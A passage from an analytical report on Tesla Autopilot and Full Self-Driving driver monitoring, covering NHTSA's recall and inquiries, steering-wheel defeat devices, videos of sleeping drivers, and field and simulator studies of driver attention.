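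The mix of crashes offers a slightly better test, because an attentive driver can prevent many frontal collisions but can do little once a car starts to skid. If the remedy made drivers more attentive, frontal collisions should have become a smaller share of crashes. Their share rose instead, from 31 percent of the 216 earlier crashes to 45 percent of the 20 later ones. However, if nothing had changed, a share at least that high would occur by chance about 15 percent of the time. Tesla's separate update for wet roads could also have raised the frontal share by preventing skids.

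### What a proper before-and-after comparison needs

NHTSA asked Tesla for most of the necessary data. It requested monthly mileage with and without Autopilot from January 2021 until the recall, and weekly mileage afterwards, with separate totals for cars with and without the remedy. It also requested the date each car installed the update, every strike and suspension, and, for each later crash, the time between the last hands-on-wheel warning and the impact.

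With those figures, an analyst could compare each car's record before and after its update, and compare updated cars with cars not yet updated that were driven in the same week. The second comparison matters because traffic and weather change between December and April. It was possible because Tesla released the update in stages, starting with cars that had a cabin camera and one of its two newer Autopilot computers. But cars were not assigned to the two groups at random. Older cars have different sensors and perhaps different kinds of owners, and people who install an update promptly may also drive more carefully. The group without the update also shrank quickly, to about one car in ten by the first quarterly report.

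Warnings are more frequent than crashes, which are rare, but counting them would not show whether the update changed drivers' behaviour, because stricter monitoring produces more warnings even if drivers behave as before. A later fall in warnings could mean that drivers were watching the road more, that they had learned how long they could look away before a warning, or that Tesla had relaxed the settings. A better measure would apply the same definition of looking away to camera recordings from before and after the update. Those recordings would come only from owners who agree to share cabin footage with Tesla, and they may behave better than those who refuse.

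Drivers' behavior after a suspension could reveal more about their motives. A driver who supervises Autopilot better after losing it for a week may be trying to avoid another suspension. A simple before-and-after comparison would exaggerate the effect, because drivers tend to reach the limit after an unusually bad spell and would probably have improved somewhat anyway. Analysts could partly correct for this by comparing drivers who only just reached the limit with drivers who stopped one shutdown short of it. If the first group improved much more, many drivers who neglect the road must be able to watch it when they risk another suspension.

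### More reliance on the camera, fewer reminders

Tesla was already experimenting with fewer reminders before the recall. Stopford reported in *Tesla to learn fate in US Autopilot investigation* that NHTSA wrote to the company in July 2023 about an Autopilot configuration that let people drive for extended periods without prompts. The agency threatened fines of up to $26,315 a day if Tesla did not answer.

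The main changes since then have been to FSD rather than Autopilot. Tesla's release notes are the best evidence of how it intended the software to work. According to the notes for FSD version 12.4, from mid-2024, the cabin camera became the main check on the driver. The car no longer asked for force on the steering wheel when the camera could clearly see the driver looking ahead. It still asked if sunglasses, a low hat brim or poor light hid the driver's eyes. Later that year, Tesla extended camera monitoring to drivers wearing sunglasses.

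Musk's remarks suggest a bigger change. At Tesla's annual meeting in November 2025, he told shareholders that the company was almost comfortable letting people text while using FSD and might allow it within a month or two, after checking its safety data. In December, when a user on his social network X asked about texting with the latest version, he replied that it was allowed depending on the surrounding traffic. His post doesn't replace the owner's manual or change the law, which bans texting at the wheel in nearly every state. It also doesn't establish how the software responds to phone use. But many owners were likely to hear about it, and they would expect Tesla's chief executive to know what the system allows.

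By late 2026, according to press accounts, the relaxation had reached the release notes, in version 15's looser monitoring for the faster driving profiles.

These changes involve two separate decisions, about how the car detects inattention and how much inattention it allows. Replacing steering force with a camera can improve supervision, and fewer requests to tug the wheel may only spare the driver an irritation. Letting drivers look at a phone for longer lowers the standard, however good the camera is. It also makes warnings and suspensions a less reliable measure of attention, because if the software stops treating a long look at a phone as inattention, both will fall while drivers watch the road less.

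Tesla has a commercial reason to relax the standard, since Musk said that customers badly want to text. His claim is weaker evidence than a survey, because he had an interest in making FSD sound attractive. Still, Tesla would have little to gain from requiring less supervision if it expected customers to insist on supervising.

### What the FSD inquiries are about

The 2023 recall concerned drivers who did not watch the road. NHTSA's newer inquiries into FSD, which are still open, deal mainly with the system's own mistakes. The agency is examining whether FSD can see the road, obey traffic laws and warn the driver in time.

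The most advanced investigation began in October 2024 after crashes in sun glare and other conditions that reduced visibility. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and Tesla added software to detect when their view is poor. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

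Tesla reported the fatal crash seven months after it happened and began work on an update the next day. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents. NHTSA did not know which cars had received it or when. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its internal data had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis and plans to examine how well the updated software detects poor visibility and what warnings it gives (NHTSA, 2026).

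Driver attention still matters in these crashes, because someone who is watching the road can see the glare and take over before any alert. But late alerts leave little time for a driver who relies on them, and drivers may not know how much worse the cameras see than they do. The nine incidents can't be counted as misuse without evidence of what each driver was doing.

Another inquiry began in October 2025 and covers about 2.88 million cars. *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 新浪网, reports that it concerns FSD running red lights and entering lanes meant for oncoming traffic. NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 9 March 2026 to hand over video and vehicle data from the incidents. Even a careful driver could fail to prevent such a mistake. A driver approaching a red light has to decide whether the car is braking late or not braking at all, and by the time this is clear it may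 be too late to stop before the junction.

In April 2026 NHTSA closed another Tesla inquiry, into a feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone, after finding mostly minor, low-speed damage and no injuries, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. Tesla had released software updates that fixed the problems it identified. NHTSA also closed an inquiry into sudden braking for no visible reason because it saw little evidence of danger. In both cases the agency said that closing an inquiry does not mean there is no defect. Likewise, if NHTSA closed RQ24009 without further action, that alone would not show that the recall had made drivers watch the road.

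## Defeat devices and drivers found asleep

Stricter driver monitoring works only if drivers don't bypass it. Since 2017, companies have sold steering-wheel weights that silence a Tesla's reminders to hold the wheel. Police and passing motorists have also reported Tesla drivers asleep in moving cars, though falling asleep, unlike buying a weight, may be unintentional.

### Autopilot Buddy

The best-documented defeat device is Autopilot Buddy, which Dolder, Falco and Reese Partners launched in 2017 and sold for $199. It was a weight that made torque sensing register a hand on the wheel even when none was there. The company promoted it through Tesla YouTubers and bloggers, and it became somewhat popular, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot ‘buddy’ hack to avoid ‘nag’ gets shut down by NHTSA*.

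NHTSA sent the company a cease-and-desist letter in June 2018. NHTSA's *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018) explains that the device's primary function was to disable a safety feature, and that the agency has authority over aftermarket devices because they are motor vehicle equipment. The company had until 29 June to certify that it had stopped all marketing, sales and distribution in the United States. Tesla had no connection with the company and supported NHTSA's action, according to Green's *Correction* (2018), an Insurance Journal report.

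*Autopilot Buddy Reviewed By NHTSA, Gets Banned in U.S*, an article on CarComplaints, quotes two defences from the seller's website. The seller said that the product was for track use only and that drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel. It also complained that, after Autosteer came out in October 2015, Tesla's updates had cut the time between reminders from thirty minutes to less than one, which upset many owners.

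The first defence is hard to believe, because lane steering has little use on a race track and, according to the website itself, the device restricted the car's safety features. It has a little truth, since torque sensing can wrongly warn an attentive driver with a light grip. The second defence is better evidence of why people bought the device. They had got used to driving for long periods without reminders and wanted to do so again.

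Owners who disliked the reminders could have switched Autopilot off for free. Buyers were comfortable letting the car steer and instead paid $199 to keep the automation without the reminders. That comes to about 80 cents an hour over 250 hours on Autopilot, perhaps a year of commuting.

Some buyers of defeat devices may have supervised carefully and only wanted quiet, so buying one doesn't prove that a driver stopped watching the road. But a driver who silences the reminders won't get them when his mind wanders or he falls asleep, which can make those lapses more dangerous.

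Tesla had been making its hold-the-wheel alerts more frequent to reduce misuse, and demand for the device came from some owners who wanted to avoid them. Drivers who knowingly accept the risk of not supervising would be expected to react this way. More frequent alerts could have made most drivers more attentive while leading a minority to disable the check altogether, and the overall effect would depend on the sizes of the two groups.

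### Phone mounts and shoulder pain

NHTSA's letter stopped US sales of Autopilot Buddy, at least for a while. The company's website first offered it only to customers abroad and then listed it as discontinued, according to Car Throttle's *‘Autopilot Cheat’ Device Under Fire From NHTSA*. Later in 2018 the product returned as a "phone mount", which Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot ‘buddy’ hack to avoid ‘nag’ relaunches as ‘phone mount’* describes as an attempt to get around the ban.

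Other sellers also marketed their weights for innocent uses. Amazon took down several listings after reports that drivers were using the products to trick Autopilot. IoT World Today's *Amazon Pulls Steering Wheel Weights Used to Trick Teslas* notes that sellers often advertised them as phone holders or as relief for shoulder pain. The Daily Beast's *Amazon Pulls Devices That Tesla Drivers Use to Trick Their Vehicles* also mentions products sold as "wheel knobs".

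These descriptions make enforcement harder. Autopilot Buddy was advertised as a "nag reduction device", so NHTSA had little trouble establishing its purpose. If a listing mentions only sore shoulders, a regulator has to show what the product does in a car, and an online marketplace may not notice the listing until someone complains.

The market for weights shows that some drivers wanted them, but not whether one Autopilot driver in a hundred used one or one in ten thousand. Neither NHTSA's notice nor these news reports include a sales figure, and Tesla does not appear to have published how often its cars detect a defeat device. Sales would be only a rough guide to use, because some buyers stop using their devices and some drivers improvise their own.

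Wheel weights also matter less now that Tesla uses the cabin camera as the main check on drivers using FSD. Some drivers have started evading the camera instead.

### Tests with nobody in the driver's seat

In April 2021, shortly after the crash in Spring, Texas, Consumer Reports tested whether a Tesla could detect an absent driver. On a closed track, a Model Y on Autopilot kept following the lane lines with the driver's seat empty and gave no warning. The test showed that the car's monitoring could fail at the basic task of confirming that a driver was present, but it could not show what had happened in Spring, where the NTSB later found that someone had been driving.

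Critics of Tesla made a similar claim in 2023. They said they had tested two cars with the same result and had videos of Teslas driving with no one in the seat, according to Auto Connected Car News' *TESLA Full-Self Driving Can’t Tell If Driver is Sleeping, a Teddy Bear* (2023). They were also accusing Tesla of duping regulators, so their tests carry less weight than an independent organisation's.

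Both tests are evidence that a determined owner could have left the driver's seat, but they did not measure how many owners did so or wanted to.

### Police reports and roadside videos

In the most serious recent case of a sleeping driver, a Tesla entered closed lanes on Interstate 80 near Fairfield, California, at freeway speed late on 13 October 2026 and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The officers had been investigating an earlier fatal crash, and flares and cones marked the closure. The 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep and that the car was in Full Self-Driving mode, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*.

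His admission that he was asleep is fairly credible because it counts against him. His claim about FSD needs more support, since it could shift some of the blame to Tesla. Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on* points out that the California Highway Patrol did not say whether the system was on throughout the incident. When Hindustan Times' *California man crashes into police car after falling asleep* appeared, the investigation was still open and the authorities had announced no charges. The reported statement also doesn't include whether he meant to sleep, and he may simply have been tired.

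The Ontario Provincial Police stopped a Model Y in Ottawa in November 2026, before anything went wrong. An officer reported that the driver's eyes were closed and hands were off the wheel. The driver received a C$490 penalty for sleeping, and Canadian police caught other sleeping Tesla drivers that year, according to *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026).

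In many other cases, the evidence is what someone saw from another car. ABC7 News described two videos from Los Angeles freeways, one from March 2019, in which Tesla drivers appeared asleep in traffic. In May 2026, a witness filmed a Tesla Cybertruck driver apparently sleeping on Highway 101 in Marin County at about 4 p.m., according to enikos.gr's *Βίντεο*. The Highway Patrol responded that sleeping at the wheel breaks state law even when the car has self-driving features.

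A witness in the next lane may have only a few seconds to judge whether a driver is asleep, and a driver looking down at a phone can seem to have closed eyes. Teslarati reported a case in which police reached a supposedly sleeping driver within about two minutes of receiving calls and found the driver attentive. The driver could have woken up by then, or the callers could have been wrong. Teslarati, which generally favours Tesla, also raised the possibility of a medical emergency.

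Witnesses often can't tell which system is running. Carscoops counted at least three videos of sleeping Tesla drivers that circulated within a couple of weeks in 2026. In one, a woman appears to nod off in a Model X, but it is unclear whether the car was on Autopilot or FSD. Judging the driver monitoring requires knowing which was on, because the two systems check drivers differently.

### The NBC News count

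In 2026, an NBC News investigation identified 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, including 17 posted that year, according to *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), from Raja Krishnamoorthi's office. NBC also found 13 cases of fines for dangerous use of the system, according to Darth Sahara's *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом* (2026), published on a Russian technology site.

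The fines are better evidence than the videos that something happened on the road, because a police officer had to decide that a driver had broken the law. But the number of fines is a poor measure of how often drivers misuse these systems, because it depends on how many officers are on the road, what they can see and whether they record the car's driver-assistance system.

Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, cited the videos in a letter to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy on 9 September. He asked five questions, which come down to the following:

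- Does NHTSA know about the videos, and has it assessed whether they point to a systemic problem with Tesla's monitoring?
- Has it discussed them with Tesla, and what has Tesla said about how often drivers behave this way?
- What data does it have on inattention and drowsiness in Autopilot and FSD crashes, and how many such incidents has it identified since January 2024?
- How well does the cabin camera work, including when something blocks it or hides the driver's eyes?
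- What findings would lead NHTSA to treat the monitoring as a safety defect?

The question about frequency is the most useful for studying misuse. Tesla's cars record warnings and suspensions even when nobody is filming, so the company could provide far better numbers than a search for videos can.

Krishnamoorthi asked for an answer by 30 September. CNA reported that Tesla, the department and NHTSA did not immediately respond to requests for comment, and the department does not appear to have published a reply since. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* had predicted this, arguing that letters from Congress alone rarely move an agency to act.

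### How many sleepers do 43 videos represent?

The 43 videos do not show how often drivers fall asleep, because nobody knows how many sleeping drivers went unfilmed. Drivers were covering 20 million miles a day on FSD early in 2026, which would come to about 5 billion miles by early September if that pace held. Even if all 17 videos posted in 2026 show drivers who were really asleep while using FSD that year, the estimated frequency of sleep over those miles depends on what share of episodes end up in a video that NBC finds.

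| Share of sleeping episodes that NBC counts | Episodes implied | FSD miles per episode |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 17 | 300 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7 million | 3,000 |

In the last row, someone who drives 1,000 miles a month on FSD falls asleep about once every three months, while in the first row almost nobody ever falls asleep. The videos are compatible with either row, but the first is very unlikely because most sleeping drivers are probably never filmed.

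The growing number of videos is just as hard to interpret, because more drivers now use FSD and the subject has become popular online. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes a genre of posts in which owners sleep, play games, watch television or work on a laptop while the car drives. One man boasted that he had beaten the camera. If such clips attract attention, people have a reason to film more of them and to exaggerate.

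Some clips of sleeping drivers may be staged. A sleeping driver cannot hold the phone, so if he posts a clip of himself, either a passenger filmed it or he set up a camera beforehand. If he set up a camera, he either planned to sleep or was pretending. A driver who closes his eyes in traffic to pretend is still misusing the system, but his clip is poor evidence that Tesla owners trust their cars enough to sleep.

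People also fall asleep in cars without automation. The Detroit Bureau, citing the American Sleep Foundation, reports that about 20 percent of American adult drivers admit to having fallen asleep at the wheel in the past year. If each of the 3.2 million Teslas in NHTSA's FSD investigation had one driver, and those drivers were typical, about 640,000 of them would fall asleep at the wheel at least once a year even if FSD had no effect. Many of these episodes may be very short, and some drivers may not remember or admit them. Still, the estimate is so much larger than 43 that the videos cannot show whether automation makes sleep more common.

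Videos of sleeping drivers may exaggerate the difference between Teslas and other cars, because automation lets a driver sleep for longer. In an ordinary car, a sleeping driver soon drifts out of the lane and either wakes or crashes, while a Level 2 car can keep going for miles. If a driver sleeps for ten minutes instead of three seconds, other motorists have 200 times as long to notice and film it. Teslas could therefore dominate the videos even if their drivers fell asleep no more often than anyone else.

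The longer episodes have mixed effects on safety. Lane steering may save a driver who would otherwise have left the road after a few seconds. But it also keeps a sleeping driver moving at speed until the car meets something it can't handle, such as a closed lane. It may also tempt people to drive when they are too tired.

### Choosing to sleep and choosing to drive tired

When a driver is found asleep, a defeat device in the car is the best sign that he planned to sleep, or at least to stop supervising. Big Think reported a case in which a witness saw a Tesla driver apparently asleep on a freeway at about 65 mph, with something tied around the steering wheel. If the witness was right about both, the driver had prepared to keep his hands off the wheel, but he may still have intended to watch the road and dozed off later.

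Without such preparation, being found asleep is weak evidence that a driver chose to sleep. People can fall asleep without knowing it, and some don't believe they slept until researchers show them the footage, according to CleanTechnica's *You (Yes, YOU!) Can Fall Asleep While Using ADAS* (2022). A driver who tells police he was awake may therefore be sincere. Supervising a car that rarely needs help also gives a tired driver little to do.

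A driver who falls asleep unintentionally may still have chosen to keep driving while drowsy. The Detroit Bureau describes a driver near San Francisco who woke up and then fell asleep again while another motorist tried several times to wake him by honking. If he realised what had happened, he could have pulled over, so the second episode is harder to excuse than the first. Carrying on would be a form of delegation if he was counting on the car to cope, but people without driver assistance also keep driving when they should stop.

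Tesla has encouraged some drowsy drivers to use automation. After a 2025 software update, cars that detected drowsiness reportedly displayed the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". Krishnamoorthi objected that FSD needs constant supervision, which a drowsy driver is less able to provide. He accepted that the advice might be reasonable for an alert driver who had briefly drifted out of the lane.

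The message makes more sense if the driver would otherwise continue by hand, because FSD could at least keep the car in its lane. But tired drivers probably also include some who would otherwise stop to rest, and for them the message makes much less sense because it gives them a reason to stay on the road. A driver who follows it hands over more control, on the manufacturer's advice, when he is least able to supervise.

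## Observation of drivers in instrumented cars

Researchers have used cameras inside ordinary cars to record weeks or months of routine driving. These recordings can show how much of the time drivers neglect the road, which crash files cannot. The results depend heavily on what the researchers chose to measure, and two teams that used data from the same MIT project seem to contradict each other.

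### Ready for trouble but looking away for longer

Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT concluded in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) that the Tesla drivers they recorded "maintain functional vigilance". They examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and found what they called a tricky situation in about 8,700 of them. According to *MIT Study*, a summary by Rei on the technology site Slashdot, the cars covered 323,384 miles, 34.8 percent of them on Autopilot. Drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6 percent of the tricky situations and responded promptly in another 4.5 percent. The researchers classed the remaining 4.9 percent as "other" and recorded no slow or missed responses.

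Alberto Morando and colleagues, also at MIT, found that drivers looked away from the road for longer when Autopilot was on. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021) uses glances from around 290 occasions on highways when drivers switched Autopilot off without any emergency. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (Ebel, Berger and colleagues, 2022) reports that the average glance down or toward the centre screen lasted 0.3 seconds longer than in manual driving. The share of glances lasting more than two seconds was 425 percent higher than in manual driving.

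Electrek reports that the wider project recorded Model S and Model X owners over nearly 500,000 miles. The two teams therefore studied similar people in similar cars, and their findings conflict mainly because they measured different things. Fridman's team measured whether drivers were ready when something difficult happened, while Morando's team measured where drivers looked when little was happening. A driver can look at the screen for three seconds on a clear, straight road and still look up well before a difficult merge.

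Looking away for longer matters most when a hazard appears suddenly, like the fire engine in Culver City that came into view only when another vehicle moved aside. Suppose that drivers spend 2 percent of their time in long glances away from the road when driving manually and 10 percent on Autopilot, and that they miss any sudden hazard that appears during one. If ten such hazards occur in the recorded miles, drivers have an 82 percent chance of missing none at the manual rate and a 35 percent chance at the Autopilot rate. Fridman's data could therefore easily contain no missed hazards even if Autopilot made drivers five times as likely to miss a sudden one.

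His team's sample also made missed hazards hard to find because it was drawn from disengagements. If a driver overlooked a hazard and the car got past it with Autopilot still on, the episode was left out. The finding of no misses also depends partly on what the roughly 425 situations in the "other" category were.

The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* notes that the dataset contained no crashes. But the drivers covered only about 112,500 miles on Autopilot. Tesla's figure for the average American driver is one major collision per 660,000 miles, which would mean 0.17 expected collisions over that distance. Even if Autopilot had doubled the risk, the chance of recording none would be about 71 percent.

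The drivers in Fridman's study also had frequent reason to stay alert. Autopilot disengaged about once every six miles, and a tricky situation came up about once every 13. Complacency research suggests that people supervise automation worst when it rarely fails, so the result is weak evidence about how well drivers supervise newer software that needs intervention much less often.

In *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021), Morando and colleagues asked whether prolonged use of Autopilot reduced drivers' attention. They recorded 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways. Immediately after engaging Autopilot, the owners looked down and at the centre screen more, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32 percent.

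Boredom from monitoring the system for a long time cannot cause a change that quick. Drivers may feel free to turn their attention elsewhere once they switch on Autopilot, or they may switch it on because they already want to do so. Either explanation would fit the Delray Beach crash, which happened about ten seconds after the driver engaged Autosteer.

### Four weeks in a borrowed Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) worked with MIT to study how drivers' behavior changes as they get used to a Level 2 system. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) describes ten volunteers who borrowed a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and checks for them with torque sensing. At first, the volunteers were about as engaged with Pilot Assist as without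 it. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. The researchers counted handling electronics or taking both hands off the wheel as disengagement.

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data from those ten drivers, now called group A, and added 19 more drivers. The full set covers about 8,620 miles on limited-access highways in model year 2017 cars, recorded between November 2016 and May 2019. Volvo dealers updated the Pilot Assist software twice during that time, so each group drove a different version. In the table, "other tasks" include holding or using a phone, pressing controls, eating and grooming.

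| Group and weeks | Hours on Pilot Assist | Other tasks, manual driving | Other tasks, Pilot Assist | Both hands off, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 0.5% |
| A, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 6.2% |
| B, weeks 1–2 | 2.4 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 0.1% |
| B, weeks 3–4 | 0.6 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| C, weeks 1–2 | 18.0 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 1.5% |
| C, weeks 3–4 | 7.9 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 2.0% |

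Drivers in groups A and B did other tasks less with Pilot Assist than in manual driving at first, and more later. Trust theories predict this pattern, but the evidence comes from very little driving. Group B's 24.7 percent amounts to about nine minutes of other tasks among ten people, and group A's hands-off driving in the second half totals about four minutes, so one person's habits could produce either figure.

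Group C accounted for about 26 of the 31 hours driven with Pilot Assist. From the start, its drivers spent about a third of their time with the system on other tasks, roughly twice the share in manual driving, and this barely changed over time. They seem to have needed little time to become comfortable.

Group C drove more than twice as much on highways as either other group, and their version of Pilot Assist had hands-on-wheel warnings that escalated in colour and sound. In training, groups A and B heard mostly about how to use the system and what its limits were, while group C heard about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it. This favourable introduction could have given group C the trust that other drivers build up over weeks, but the researchers cannot separate its effect from those of the other differences.

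The figure of about a third also overstates how often group C's drivers were looking away. The analysts coded hands and activities from a camera above the driver and did not report glances. Across all driving modes, group C's drivers spent 9 percent of their time holding a phone but only 0.5 percent manipulating one. A driver holding a phone may still be watching the road, although she is less ready to steer.

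Many of the volunteers hardly used Pilot Assist. It was on for about 7 percent of group A's highway time, 10 percent of group B's and 35 percent of group C's. Overall, the odds of using either Pilot Assist or adaptive cruise control were 10 percent lower in the second half of the trial. Some drivers were therefore reluctant to use the automation, while those who did use it took advantage of it to do other things. Reagan and colleagues suggest that the change over time in the 2021 results may have been larger because cautious drivers gave up on the system, which would leave a more trusting group in the later data.

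### What drivers learned from Autopilot's reminders

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied reminders to pay attention among 14 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system. Each borrowed a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The software dated from 2021 and 2022, before the recall, and relied on torque sensing because Autopilot did not yet use the cabin camera to monitor drivers.

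The car's first reminder was silent and appeared on the centre screen as a small icon, a message to apply slight force to the wheel and a flashing blue light. If the driver did not respond, the car added one tone and then two. Finally it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autosteer for the rest of the trip. Some sequences skipped stages.

Drivers received 3,858 reminders in 12,161 miles on Autopilot, or about one every three miles. They ended 98 percent of the reminders at the silent stage. Over the month, they triggered reminders more often but let fewer of them escalate.

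| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent reminders only, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a silent reminder | 3.8 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Multiplying the number of reminders by their average length gives a total, across all drivers, of about 62 minutes of active reminders to touch the wheel in the first week and 60 in the fourth. There were more reminders in the fourth week, but they were shorter on average.

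Their behaviour around the silent reminders changed too between the first week and the fourth. The time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. Time spent looking off the road, other than at the centre screen, rose by 9 points, and so did time on activities unrelated to driving. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the drivers had learned the timing of the sequence and used the gaps to do other things. They cite Atwood, Guo and Blanco, who found that people develop an internal timer for such reminders after fairly brief exposure.

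The change could still have made driving safer. If the danger of a lapse rises steeply with its length, many short lapses may be less dangerous than a few long ones. Mueller and colleagues did not measure the effect on safety, and they examined only the ten seconds before and after each reminder, so they cannot say how attention changed over whole trips.

### Hands came back more than eyes

Silent reminders did not seem to restore drivers' attention. Drivers spent about 77 percent of the time looking at the road, mirrors or windows in the ten seconds before a silent reminder, and 74 percent in the ten seconds after it. Time spent on activities unrelated to driving fell only slightly, from 26 to 23 percent.

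The reminders had a larger effect on drivers' hand position. The share of time with no hands on the wheel fell from 48 percent before the reminder to 35 percent after it. But in 37 percent of cases, drivers took both hands off within ten seconds of the reminder ending, after an average of 1.6 seconds. By the fourth week, they did so about a second sooner than in the first.

The reminder itself took drivers' eyes off the road. While it was active, the share of time they spent looking at the road fell to 56 percent, and the share spent on the centre screen rose from 12 to 32 percent because the message appeared there. A similar problem can arise when a hands-free system gives up control. *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving* (Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, 2023), a conference paper with a sample of 14 drivers, found that drivers then made shorter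 glances at the road and switched frequently between the road and the instrument panel, probably to find out what had happened.

Drivers mostly responded to the silent reminders with the steering input that the car checked for. The reminders had limited room to improve attention, though, because drivers were already looking at the road about three-quarters of the time. In 52 percent of the cases with usable video, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel when the silent reminder began, but torque sensing had failed to register it. A driver who is already watching the road learns from such a warning to tug on the wheel.

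Drivers also ended 14 percent of all reminders by turning a scroll wheel on the steering wheel, which Tesla accepted as a sign of engagement, and 3 percent by nudging the steering wheel with a knee or another part of the body. IIHS president David Harkey blamed the design, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS*. He argued that people will nudge the wheel if they are trained to think that doing so means paying attention.

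These results do not show that drivers set out to cheat. The title of IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* suggests intent, but a driver who answers a reminder promptly and then goes back to eating may think she has done what the car required. A camera that checks the eyes would require something closer to supervision, but drivers could learn its timing too, as the San Antonio driver's brief glances at the road suggest.

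### One driver and twelve lockouts

Four of the 14 drivers ignored the reminders long enough to be locked out, and one of them had 12 of the 16 lockouts. That driver tried to restart Autopilot after three of the lockouts, once within two seconds. Most people would probably notice their car slowing down while an alarm sounded continuously, so repeated lockouts suggest that a driver persistently neglects the reminders.

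The lockouts are weaker evidence about the driver's eyes. The researchers could code glances in only five of the 16, because darkness or sunglasses hid the eyes in many recordings. Only nine lockouts had usable video of the driver's hands, and in eight of those at least one hand was on the wheel when the first reminder appeared. Some of these drivers may have been resting a hand there, unsure what they were supposed to do.

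Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, which Mueller and colleagues take as a sign that the penalty works. They may well be right, but as with the recall's one-week suspensions, some improvement would probably have happened without the penalty, and all the drivers were also learning how the reminders worked. The study had no group driving the same car without lockouts, so the size of the penalty's own effect is unknown.

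### Touchscreens in Mercedes test cars

Ebel and colleagues had much more data on a narrower behaviour, drivers' use of the centre screen. Between October 2021 and January 2022, more than 100 cars in Mercedes-Benz's internal test fleet recorded what drivers touched on the screen, and a camera behind the steering wheel tracked where they looked. The researchers excluded trips with passengers, who might have touched the screen themselves, and any sequence of touches during which the level of automation changed. This left 10,139 sequences, including 714 with both adaptive cruise control and lane centring on.

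The average glance at the screen was 12 percent longer with adaptive cruise control alone than in manual driving, and 20 percent longer when lane centring was also on. The odds that a driver looked at the screen for more than two seconds at a stretch were 2.7 times as high with adaptive cruise control alone and 3.6 times as high with both. For example, if 10 percent of manual sequences included such a long glance, about 29 percent of Level 2 sequences would. Automation affected glances more than speed or bends in the road did.

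Drivers also chose different tasks when the Level 2 system was on. The odds that they used the map were 2.3 times as high as in manual driving, while their use of ordinary buttons stayed about the same. Panning around a map takes more looking than pressing a button, so drivers seem to have saved some of the harder tasks for when the system was on.

Drivers choose when to switch automation on, which complicates comparisons between driving with and without it. Suppose a driver uses her phone for six minutes of every hour and a Level 2 system for half of every hour. If she saves five of the six minutes for when the system is on, she is on the phone for 17 percent of her time with automation and 3 percent of her time without it. Automation then appears to make her five times as distracted, although her total phone use has not changed.

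Shifting tasks in this way doesn't fully explain the Volvo results. If group C's drivers had only been moving tasks from manual driving to Pilot Assist, they should have spent less of their manual driving time on other tasks as they learned to do this. Instead, that share rose from 15.2 to 18.7 percent. But other changes over the month could have hidden such a shift.

The Mercedes sample was also unusual because the drivers were using company test cars, for both testing and leisure. Some may have known the system far better than ordinary owners or had work to do on the screen. Other field studies found similar results, with some exceptions. Ebel and colleagues note that Gaspar and Carney found longer off-road glances with partial automation. Noble and colleagues found longer and more frequent glances away from the road, but no significant change in average off-road glance duration.

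### What happens when researchers control the automation

Morando found in *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation* (2019) that drivers' glances also depend on lighting and whether there is a vehicle ahead. Road studies can therefore mislead if drivers use automation mainly on easier stretches. In a simulator, researchers can decide when the automation is on.

In their 2026 simulator experiment, Cai and colleagues gave the 34 drivers no phone or other task, so the drivers' long looks at the in-car display in automated mode cannot be explained by people switching on the automation to read.

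However, all the drivers followed the same scripted route. They steered by hand on a clear country road at the start, and the automation took over in built-up areas, roadworks and a traffic jam, so the road conditions changed along with the driving mode. The display also showed the speed limit, upcoming events and how well the car could detect its surroundings, so looking at it was partly a way of supervising. The simulated car also had Level 3 automation rather than Level 2.

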